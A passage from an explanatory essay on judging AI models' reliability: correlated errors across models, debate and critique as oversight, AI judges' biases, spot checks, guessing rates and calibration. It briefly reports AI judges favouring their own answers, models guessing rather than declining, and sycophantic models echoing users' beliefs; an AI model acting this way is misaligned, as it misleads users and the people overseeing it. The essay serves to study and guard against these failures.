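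The overlap is just as large in some specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

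Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models like these could never bring the total above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. (Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the questions divided those people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.)

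Choosing models from different companies helps only modestly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims. In one test, where they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. The earlier arithmetic, in which copying half the time amounts to a correlation of 0.5, gives a similar result. For two sources that are each right 90 percent of the time, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the credence after they agree only from 95.2 to 96.1 percent. Using a more accurate model can easily make a bigger difference.

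Taking a vote among AI systems can't produce the right answer if all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2 percent of a set of maths problems, about twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That share is only 17 problems, so the figure is rough. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best single one. But most users don't know which model is best for their question, and a group of models tends to beat its average member.

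Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how much a shared answer should worry a reader, because they offer only a few wrong answers. If two agents separately give the same birth date for a minor poet, they are probably both right or both relying on the same faulty source, since a coincidence is unlikely.

These results support Magnus on agreement, but a second model can still be useful when it disagrees. Suppose the first source answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the second copies it half the time. The second will disagree with 45 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones. A user who investigates only these 90 disagreements will find 45 of the 100 errors, which makes it worth asking each question twice.

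### Asking the same model again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 people who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard science and maths questions, 50 times each. On 77 percent of the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. Its most common answer was right on 52 percent of those questions, compared with 48 percent of all the science questions, so consistency was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

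Steadiness was more informative for a smaller model told to reason step by step. Its most common answer was right 58 percent of the time overall and 72 percent of the time when its answers were steady. All these models date from 2025, but Ding saw similar overconfidence in a small check of newer Claude models.

If a model gives different answers to the same question, that is a good reason to doubt them. If the answer stays the same, it may be correct or it may be an error the model makes every time, and asking again won't show which.

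A better second question is whether the opposite is true. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and the user can see this without knowing the answer. The woman could ask in one conversation whether nitrate rose after the dairy farms opened, and in another whether it fell or stayed level. Using such pairs, Gorbett and colleagues showed that at least 11 percent of the claims two models both accepted were false. The true share was as high as 37 percent, because the check misses cases where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

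### Critique and debate

A second AI can also look for errors in the first one's answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve programming and logic problems while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In some runs only the solver argued for its solution, and in others a critic also examined it. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points.

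In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. A useful critic of code names an input that makes the program fail, which the judge can then try. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

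For the woman, this means asking a second agent to find a specific mistake, such as a skipped row or a change of laboratory, and then looking at the spreadsheet herself. Critics also report mistakes that aren't there, so she can't rely on an objection until she has checked it.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less-informed judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

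Early results depended on whether the debaters were humans or AIs. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged answers to questions about a story. They were right 84 percent of the time after a debate between humans and 74 percent after hearing one human adviser. AI debaters helped no more than one AI adviser did (78 percent after a debate, 80 percent with the adviser), partly because they quoted less useful evidence from the story.

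Newer models are better debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments before non-experts. Each question had two possible answers, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

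Even after a debate, these people did only slightly better than guessing. The results with a single adviser suggest that people can't tell from a one-sided case whether it is sound, as the experiment with Theta's explanations also found. They don't mean that asking one agent is useless, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary agent shouldn't do.

Carro and colleagues found that combining participants' separate verdicts after a debate, with more weight given to confident ones, was more accurate than relying on one person's verdict. Accuracy reached 65.3 percent, and letting participants discuss the question first did not raise it further.

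AI judges benefited less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (a drop that could be due to chance), and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Panels of identical AI judges also became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and those that were right switched more often than those that were wrong. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

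AI advisers who disagree may help a judge more by cooperating than by debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement in front of a weaker AI judge. This beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and weak judges gained most. But in one comparison on hard multiple-choice questions, the judge did best when it just read the advisers' separate answers.

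### AI systems as judges

Someone with two conflicting answers might paste both into a third AI system and ask which is better. Companies evaluate their models this way on a huge scale, so researchers have studied the biases of AI judges closely.

An AI judge can be consistent and still biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always gave the same verdict when shown the same pair of answers again. But it chose the answer in one position 62.5 percent of the time, even though every answer appeared equally often in both positions. The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that was common in 2023.

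Later in 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that an answer's position almost no longer affected the verdicts of the newest general-purpose models. Emotional tone still swayed these models, as well as a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability instead of text. When the better of two answers was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the accuracy of a typical judge of this cheaper kind fell from 99 to 42 percent. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would explain some of the drop. Both kinds of judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so a second judge may repeat the first one's mistake.

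AI judges also favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. Every model preferred its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answers, so the gap can't be due to the answers' quality.

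Models may prefer their own work because its style is familiar. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story requirements, which showed no one's writing style. The preference disappeared when the models didn't know whose selection they were judging. It returned when labels identified the selections as the judge's own or another's, even if the labels were false.

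Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model marks the wrong answer as correct. Judges underrated stronger models because they mistook some correct answers for wrong ones. Hiding which model wrote an answer can't solve either problem.

A user who still wants an AI judge should choose one from a company that made neither answer, remove the names, and reduce both answers to plain lists of claims and evidence. Asking again with the order reversed takes little effort. The most useful part of the reply is usually a reason that the user can check, because the verdict alone only adds another opinion.

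### Finding independent evidence

Two agents can be independent in one respect and not in another. If both analyse the woman's spreadsheet, the second may catch a mistake in the first one's arithmetic. Neither will notice if she mislabelled the samples, because both started from the same labels. To guard against that, she needs evidence that doesn't come from her spreadsheet, such as the council's own readings or a fresh sample tested by another laboratory. Even a rough method can be more useful than another agent, just as the independent source in the table was, though it is right only 75 percent of the time.

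Websites need the same scrutiny. Suppose an agent misreads a report and states that nitrate rose by 21 percent instead of 12. A local news site publishes the figure, a blog repeats it, and a second agent finds both pages and cites them. The woman now has two agents and two websites that agree, but all four depend on one misreading. Later agents could also find and repeat the invented references that Zhao and colleagues counted in published papers.

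She can detect this by following each page's sources back to whoever made the original measurement or observation. Pages that lead to the same origin count as one source, and a page with no traceable origin adds very little. If she can't trace the sources all the way back, the dates may show which page came first. A page archived before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is very unlikely to be repeating a chatbot's claim.

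Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying. Two pupils who both give the right answer may have worked separately, but if both make the same strange error, a teacher will suspect that one copied. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Anyone who counted those models as separate sources would have counted nearly the same evidence twice.

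Magnus asks why anyone who consults traditional sources should also use a chatbot. One answer is that an agent can find those sources quickly. If it leads the woman to the council's monitoring data and she reads the data herself, she no longer depends on the agent for the figures, though it may have missed other data that conflict with them.

### What to do when sources disagree

Suppose one agent blames the dairy farms for the nitrate and another blames a sewage works. The woman can work through the disagreement in this order:

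1. Make sure that they disagree. If one agent gives the nitrate limit as 50 milligrams per litre and another as about 11, they may just be using different scales.
2. Ask each agent for its evidence in a separate conversation, without showing it the other's answer. Then trace the evidence to its origin and count everything with the same origin once.
3. Find the first point on which they differ. Here it might be whether nitrate was already high between the sewage works and the farms.
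4. Settle that point with something other than another opinion, such as a calculation, the original document or a water sample.
5. If that isn't possible, weigh the sources by their reliability and independence. Two independent sources that are equally reliable cancel out and leave her where she started. If one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, the odds in favour of the first are 9 ÷ (7/3), or about 3.9 to 1, which is a credence of 79 percent.

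She shouldn't ask the agents to keep talking until they agree. One may simply defer to the other, and she would lose the disagreement that showed her what to check.

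## Using a track record to set a degree of trust

To weigh one source against another, a person needs some idea of how often each is right. The best evidence is usually how often each has been right before, but it is unclear who could use this evidence, since anyone who can check a source's answers seems not to need the source.

### From claims you can check to claims you can't

Goldman answers the puzzle by pointing out that a claim a novice can't check at one time may be easy to check at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether that is true, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see. If a forecaster is right about one eclipse after another, people who couldn't have calculated any of them can conclude that the forecaster knows something they don't, which gives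 them a reason to believe the next prediction before they can check it.

Repairs give the same kind of evidence. A car's owner may not know which part to replace, but can hear whether the engine starts afterwards. Goldman adds that luck is a poor explanation for correct answers when a question has many possible answers. Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions gets ten in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts, so a few people in a crowd of several thousand will manage it. Picking the one effective medicine out of 10,000 by luck is less likely, even though it takes only one guess.

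A good record on some claims supports belief in others only if the same method produces both. An astronomer's success with eclipses is a reason to believe their next eclipse prediction, but not to follow their stock tips. An agent can change methods between answers without the user noticing. If it predicted eclipses by running an astronomy program, its record supports the program's next result, but not what the model recalls from training about the history of Santa Fe.

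### How much a spot check shows

Suppose the council gives the woman with the river 5,000 scanned laboratory reports, and an agent copies the nitrate reading from each into a table. She can't compare every entry with its scan, so she checks 30 at random and finds no errors.

If the agent had copied 10 percent of the readings wrongly, the chance that all 30 she checked would be correct is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. She can more or less rule out an error rate that high. But with an error rate of 5 percent, she would find no errors 21 percent of the time, so she can't rule that out. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate that would produce no errors 5 percent of the time. For *n* checks without an error, this is roughly 3/*n*.

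| Random checks, all correct | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 30 clean checks, nearly 500 of the 5,000 readings could still be wrong. Reducing that number to about 50 takes 300 clean checks. The size of the archive makes almost no difference to the error rate that can be ruled out, so 30 checks would be about as informative for 50,000 reports. If she had found one error among the 30, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 15 percent.

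The limit is pessimistic by design. For a best single estimate, she can use a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which adds one to the number of correct answers and divides by the number of checks plus two. Thirty correct answers in thirty checks give 31/32, or about 97 percent, which is a sensible credence that the next reading is correct. The rule assumes that she began with no idea of the error rate. The estimate is the better guide when errors do about equal harm and average out, but the limit matters more when more than a few errors would do serious harm.

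Her own mistakes also affect the estimate. If she overlooks one wrong entry in five, the error rate could still be about 12 percent after 30 clean checks.

### What the sample has to match

The arithmetic holds only if every reading had the same chance of being sampled. Checking the first 30 rows, or the 30 clearest scans, would show only how the agent did on those. Checking readings that seem odd is a good way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. If six of 30 suspicious readings are wrong, that doesn't mean 20 percent of the table is wrong.

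The sample also has to contain enough of each kind of question. Suppose 500 of the reports are handwritten. A random sample of 30 would include about three of them, and three clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 63 percent, so she needs a separate sample of handwritten reports. Iyengar (2026) makes a similar point in *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, a mathematical account of reputation that judges sources claim by claim because a source that does well on average may be systematically wrong about particular claims.

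Errors that come in groups make a sample less informative than it looks. If the agent misread the column headings in one file, 30 readings from that file amount to a single check. One reading from each of 30 files is much better evidence.

Finally, the record has to belong to the model she is using. Magnus describes chatbots as moving targets because developers may adjust them between conversations. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or someone may have patched that one answer. Changes between versions can be large. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measured how often models guess when they can't answer a question correctly. The rate was 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Goldman thinks that experts with a proven record can lend credibility to the people they train, but a developer's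 success with one model is much weaker evidence about its next model.

### When a claim changes trust in its source

People often have to judge a claim and its source together, before any outcome is known. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who thinks vaccines don't cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim online that they do. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought the acquaintance very reliable, she should also become less sure of her own view.

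Bovens and Hartmann built a simple model of this. It has two kinds of source: a reliable one, which always tells the truth, and an unreliable one, whose answers have no connection with the facts. The reader doesn't know which kind is speaking. Let *t* be the reader's credence that the source is reliable, *h* the prior of the claim, and *a* the chance that an unreliable source would assert it. Then:

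credence in the claim afterwards = *h* × (*t* + (1 − *t*) × *a*) / (*t* × *h* + (1 − *t*) × *a*)

trust in the source afterwards = *t* × *h* / (*t* × *h* + (1 − *t*) × *a*)

Suppose *t* is 50 percent and an unreliable source answers by tossing a coin, so *a* is also 50 percent. The table shows 1,000 such cases for an unlikely claim and 1,000 for a likely one.

| | Claim 10% likely | Claim 90% likely |
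|---|---|---|
| Reliable source asserts it, and it is true | 50 | 450 |
| Unreliable source asserts it, and it is true | 25 | 225 |
| Unreliable source asserts it, and it is false | 225 | 25 |
| All cases in which the source asserts it | 300 | 700 |
| Credence in the claim afterwards | 75/300 = 25% | 675/700 = 96% |
| Trust in the source afterwards | 50/300 = 17% | 450/700 = 64% |

Both claims become more credible when the source asserts them, but trust in the source falls after the unlikely claim and rises after the likely one. The new level of trust then affects how much the reader should believe the source's next claim. If that claim is unrelated and has a prior of 50 percent, the reader's credence in it should be 58 percent after the unlikely claim and 82 percent after the likely one.

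People do something like this without being told to. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants read that a man had recommended either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. Some read that he was a clinical nurse specialist and others that he was a drug addict. Participants' belief in the advice depended on who gave it, and they also judged the source's reliability by how expected the advice was.

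These results depend on the coin toss more than it may seem. In the model, trust falls only if the claim's prior (*h*) is lower than the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim (*a*). The improbability of a minor poet's exact birth date, for example, is not by itself a reason to distrust the agent or doubt the date.

The value of *a* is also a reason not to give a language model much credit for sounding sensible. With the coin toss, five claims that are each 90 percent likely raise the reader's trust in their source from 50 to 95 percent, although the reader has checked none of them. That increase would be justified if unreliable sources contradicted common sense half the time. But a language model's mistakes usually sound plausible, and a sycophantic model makes claims the user already believes. If an unreliable model would also make such claims 90 percent of the time, trust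 should stay at 50 percent.

### Why plausibility can't replace outcomes

Merdes and colleagues tested how well a reader could learn whom to trust in this way. They simulated readers who started with mild trust in a source, about 0.66, and no idea whether a claim was true. Each reader received ten reports on the claim from that source. Some readers used a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model. Others used Erik Olsson's, in which a source can be less accurate than a coin toss. Vallinder and Olsson explain in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (2014) that a reader who thinks a source is that bad treats its reports as evidence for the opposite.

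Readers who revised their trust ended up hardly more accurate than readers who kept it at 0.66 throughout. With either model, readers failed to notice when the source lied every time, because ten lies about the same thing are as consistent with each other as ten true reports, and a reader who starts with some trust believes them. Telling readers beforehand how often such claims were true helped those using Olsson's model detect liars in some conditions but made them less accurate in others.

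A reader who updates on one report at a time, without revising earlier credences, will also end up with beliefs that depend on the order of the reports. Suppose a source that the reader trusts at 50 percent makes a claim with a prior of 50 percent, and the reader's credence in the claim rises to 75 percent. The source then makes the unlikely claim from the table, and the reader's trust in the source falls to 17 percent. The reader should now lower the credence in the first claim to 58 percent, which is what it would have been if the unlikely claim had come first.

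Reconsidering all the reports together removes this effect. But Merdes and colleagues object that the reader's initial trust then influences the result no matter how many reports come in, so the model no longer shows how to learn from experience whom to trust.

They contrast this kind of learning with a pregnancy test, whose makers can compare its results with who turned out to be pregnant. Such outcomes are much better evidence when they are available. It makes sense to start checking an agent after it says something implausible, but a run of plausible statements is a poor reason to stop checking.

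Even with a record of outcomes, someone may have to choose which part of it to use, because the same answer belongs to several groups of cases. Suppose the woman is 80 percent sure that her stretch of river is within the nitrate limit, and an agent says that it isn't. The agent has been right on 90 percent of questions about water chemistry, but on only 60 percent of a handful of questions about small rivers. Her credence should fall to 31 percent if she uses the broader record, but only to 73 percent if she uses the narrower one. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

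On one recent view, the evidence in such cases may not favour either record, so a reasonable person could adopt either degree of trust and choose between them on practical grounds, such as the harm misplaced trust would do. Averaging the two doesn't avoid the problem, because she would still have to decide how much weight each deserves. The problem is serious when the source is a colleague who has had only one quarrel at work, but less so with an agent, which can answer another 50 questions about small rivers in a few minutes. If she can check those answers, the narrower record will soon be long enough to use.

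### Choosing advisers by their records

Huang's *Track Records* presents a computer simulation in which a community became less accurate when its members listened to whoever had been right most often.

The simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In every round, each of them tosses the coin once and revises their estimate, some more carefully than others. They also give some weight to the average estimate of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far. Everyone can see everyone else's complete, error-free record. The scientists still end up less accurate on average than if they had ignored each other, and the colleagues they consult most are less likely to be the most accurate.

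Early on, a good record is often due to luck. The lucky scientists attract attention, and their errors spread. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the scientists' opinions are too similar for the records to distinguish good scientists from bad ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, someone who thinks the figure is 70 percent will predict the tosses hardly any better than someone who thinks it is 72.

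Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone, accuracy improved greatly. When half of them chose their informants at random, accuracy improved only a little, since opinions stayed more varied but some scientists were listening to poor informants. Huang acknowledges that waiting is often impractical because predictions in some fields are rare or expensive to test. Huang also discusses a more hopeful model by Bruner and Holman, in which people slowly learn whom to consult and good networks emerge.

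The danger of early luck applies directly to choosing between AI models. Suppose 19 models are each right 80 percent of the time and a twentieth is right 95 percent of the time. On a test of five questions, about six of the ordinary models will get a perfect score, while the best one has nearly a one in four chance of getting at least one question wrong. The second part of Huang's explanation applies less directly, because a model doesn't change its answers when a user starts to prefer it. A similar effect could happen more slowly if developers train new models on text that popular ones wrote.

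### Does success on one topic carry over to the next?

All of Huang's scientists work on a single problem, and Magnus doubts that a chatbot's record on one problem is much use even for a neighbouring one. With an ordinary source, he says, people can test the parts of a subject they know and then trust the source on the rest, because it would be a coincidence if its knowledge ended where theirs did. But ChatGPT could give a pretty good account of the argument from inductive risk, which Magnus asked about first, and then give wrong answers about the lesser-known James–Rudner–Douglas thesis.

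Language models are trained on what people have written, so they tend to be most accurate on widely covered topics, which are also the ones readers tend to know. A reader who tests a model only on familiar facts is therefore likely to overestimate how well it will do on unfamiliar ones. Obscure questions whose answers take some effort to look up are a better test.

Newer models are far more accurate than the one Magnus used, but they are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and within each group they differed only in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. But when they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four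 times each, they succeeded only 86 percent of the time on average.

If every try had an independent 3 percent chance of failing, a model would pass all 16 tries only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors were concentrated in a minority of the groups. Across all the models, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The 97 percent average therefore combines questions that a model nearly always gets right with a few that it often gets wrong.

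The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these are not a fair sample of easy questions. They weren't trivial for people either, since individuals working with pen and paper got 91 percent right, counting only the first question in each group.

The results support Magnus in that a model's overall score is a poor guide to how well it will answer a particular kind of question. The woman shouldn't assume that an agent that writes good code can read a smudged figure on a scanned form. But the results don't support Magnus on narrower records. The best models were consistent on most groups, so a record on one narrow kind of question can be a good guide to the next question of that kind.

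### How often models guess

A source's reliability depends on how much it knows and on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) measures both with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and refusals. A rate of 51 percent therefore means that the model answered wrongly, instead of refusing, on 51 percent of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers are false.

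Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but guess at different rates on the other 40.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Refusals | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 37 | 3 | 62% |
| 51% | 20 | 20 | 75% |
| 4% | 2 | 38 | 97% |

The three models know the same amount, but an answer from the last one deserves far more trust. The rate varies widely among real models. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, higher than the September figure for GPT-6 Astra, so a newer version doesn't always guess less.

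A model with very little knowledge can also have a low guessing rate. The lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1 percent, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. The most accurate model there, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 percent of the questions correctly. Its overall score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43. That implies it answered about 24 percent wrongly and declined about 9 percent, so roughly three quarters of the answers it gave were right. The test questions are hard and cover specialised fields, so the same models should do better on everyday ones.

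### Stated confidence and the Brier score

A user can ask a model how sure it is of an answer. Its stated confidence is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 percent of the claims it makes with 70 percent confidence are true.

The usual way to score such statements is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each claim, subtract the stated probability from 1 if the claim is true or from 0 if it is false, and square the result. The score is the average over all the claims, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of heads scores 0.49 if the coin lands heads and 0.09 if it lands tails. (Huang's scientists are scored in the same way, except that Huang subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better.)

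Suppose three models each assess the same 100 claims, of which 70 are true.

| Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for every claim | 0.27 |
| 70% for every claim | 0.21 |
| 90% for 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 40% for the other 40, of which 16 are true | 0.15 |

The model that always gives 95 percent is overconfident. The one that always gives 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the reader tell true claims from false ones. The last model gets the best score because it is calibrated and also separates more likely claims from less likely ones. Under this rule, forecasters expect the best score when they report their actual confidence. A forecaster who thinks a claim is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.27 for 95 percent and 0.25 for 50 percent, where lower is better.

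Earlier studies mostly found that chatbots are overconfident. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely after its basic training, but much less closely after the further training that made it a chatbot. That year, Miao Xiong and colleagues asked several models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that most of the figures were between 80% and 100%, well above the models' accuracy. In 2024, Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models were better calibrated on short factual questions but still overstated their confidence.

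All of those models are now out of date, and the wide range of guessing rates in 2026 suggests that their successors differ here too. A user can check a particular model by recording its stated confidence beside the result of each spot check. If an agent's "95 percent" claims are true 70 percent of the time, the user can read "95 percent" as 70 percent for that kind of question and that version of the model. This correction works only if the overconfidence is steady, and it can't help with a model that expresses the same confidence in everything it says.

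### Setting and revising trust by topic

The woman can put these methods together to decide how far to rely on the agent's table of nitrate readings.

1. **Divide the work into narrow topics.** Copying typed reports and copying handwritten ones are separate topics, and explaining why nitrate rose is another. She also notes which version of the model did the work and which tools it used.
2. **Choose a starting figure.** If published tests of the same version suggest that it reads forms correctly about 90 percent of the time, she can begin as though she had already seen nine correct readings and one wrong one. That gives the published figure some influence, but her own checks will soon outweigh it.
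3. **Check a random sample from each topic.** Suppose all 30 of the typed readings she checks are correct, but only 25 of 30 handwritten ones.
4. **Add the results to the starting figure.** For typed reports, this gives 39 correct out of 40, or 97.5 percent. For handwritten ones, it gives 34 out of 40, or 85 percent.
5. **Use the error rates to decide what else to check.** If comparing a reading with its scan takes a minute, an hour spent on handwritten reports will turn up about nine errors, while an hour on typed ones will turn up one or two. She should start with the handwritten reports, and she could finish all 500 in a long day.
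6. **Keep checking a few at random.** If the results get worse, she should lower her trust in that topic and go back to the readings she has already accepted. If the developer releases a new version, she should return to the starting figure and draw a new sample. She can also give the new version some of the forms that she has already checked by hand, which makes it easy to compare the two.
7. **Check the claims with the most at stake individually.** An adviser can build up credibility on small matters and spend it on a large one, and even an honest agent with a 97.5 percent record is wrong once in 40 readings. If her complaint to the council depends on a single reading from 2024, she should look at that scan herself.

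## What to believe about a claim that cannot yet be settled

The agent told the woman that the new dairy farms caused the rise in nitrate. No document contains the answer, and she can't calculate it from her spreadsheet. The agent's track record doesn't help much either, because nobody has confirmed or refuted its earlier explanations of this kind. Until someone takes more samples, she has to decide what attitude to take to the claim, and that depends partly on why it is unsettled.

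### Six reasons why a claim may be unsettled

| Reason | Example | What could make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested it | Nitrate is higher below the farms than above them | Sampling at both places |
| A test would cost too much | Closing all the farms would halve the nitrate within ten years | Testing a smaller claim, such as the effect of fencing off one stream for two years |
| It is about the future | Nitrate will pass 50 milligrams per litre | Adding a place and a date, then waiting |
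| The evidence is lost | Nitrate was lower in 1950, when nobody measured it | Usually nothing, unless an old record turns up |
| It is too vague | The farms are bad for the river | Naming a measurement and a threshold |
| No observation could bear on it | The world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories of an earlier past | Nothing |

(The last example is Bertrand Russell's.)

Rewording helps most with vague claims, but it produces a different claim. "The farms are bad for the river" could become "nitrate averages at least 5 milligrams per litre higher downstream of the farms than upstream". If that is false, the farms may still harm the river in other ways, such as by filling it with silt. The woman should also choose the wording before she sees the readings, since afterwards she could easily pick a threshold that gives the answer she expects.

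A prediction without a date may be impossible to refute. If someone says only that nitrate "will" pass 50, and it hasn't by the end of 2030, they can reply that it still might. If they say it will pass 50 at the road bridge by the end of 2030, their prediction will be clearly true or false on 1 January 2031.

People can be wrong about whether evidence is lost, because a claim that left no trace of its own may still conflict with something that people recorded carefully. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, mentions the question of whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967. He spent that day in Quebec, where he gave a famous speech in Montreal, so he can't have been walking in Paris, even though the question sounds impossible to answer now.

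People can also be too quick to call a claim untestable in principle. The blog essay *On the suspension of belief and disbelief* discusses Richard Dawkins's distinction between temporary agnosticism, for questions that evidence could settle, and permanent agnosticism, for questions to which evidence doesn't apply. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte claimed that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, scientists were identifying elements in the Sun from the lines in its spectrum.

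### Falsifiability

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the figure derived from Newton's. Astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a different result would have counted against Einstein's theory.

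Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority. The first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper thought that if a theory is compatible with whatever people do, the fact that it fits what they did is no evidence for it.

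Agents can easily produce explanations of this kind. Suppose the agent writes that the farms are raising nitrate, although rain may dilute it and groundwater may delay it for years. That claim is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change, so no reading from the next few years could refute it. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent should be able to state the conditions under which its conclusion would fail. The woman can ask for those conditions. If the agent replies that equally high nitrate upstream would make it drop the claim, she knows where to take a sample.

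The main difficulty with falsifiability is that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906. The prediction about the river also depends on the assumptions that the laboratory measured correctly and that nobody mixed up the bottles. If the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions behind the test is wrong.

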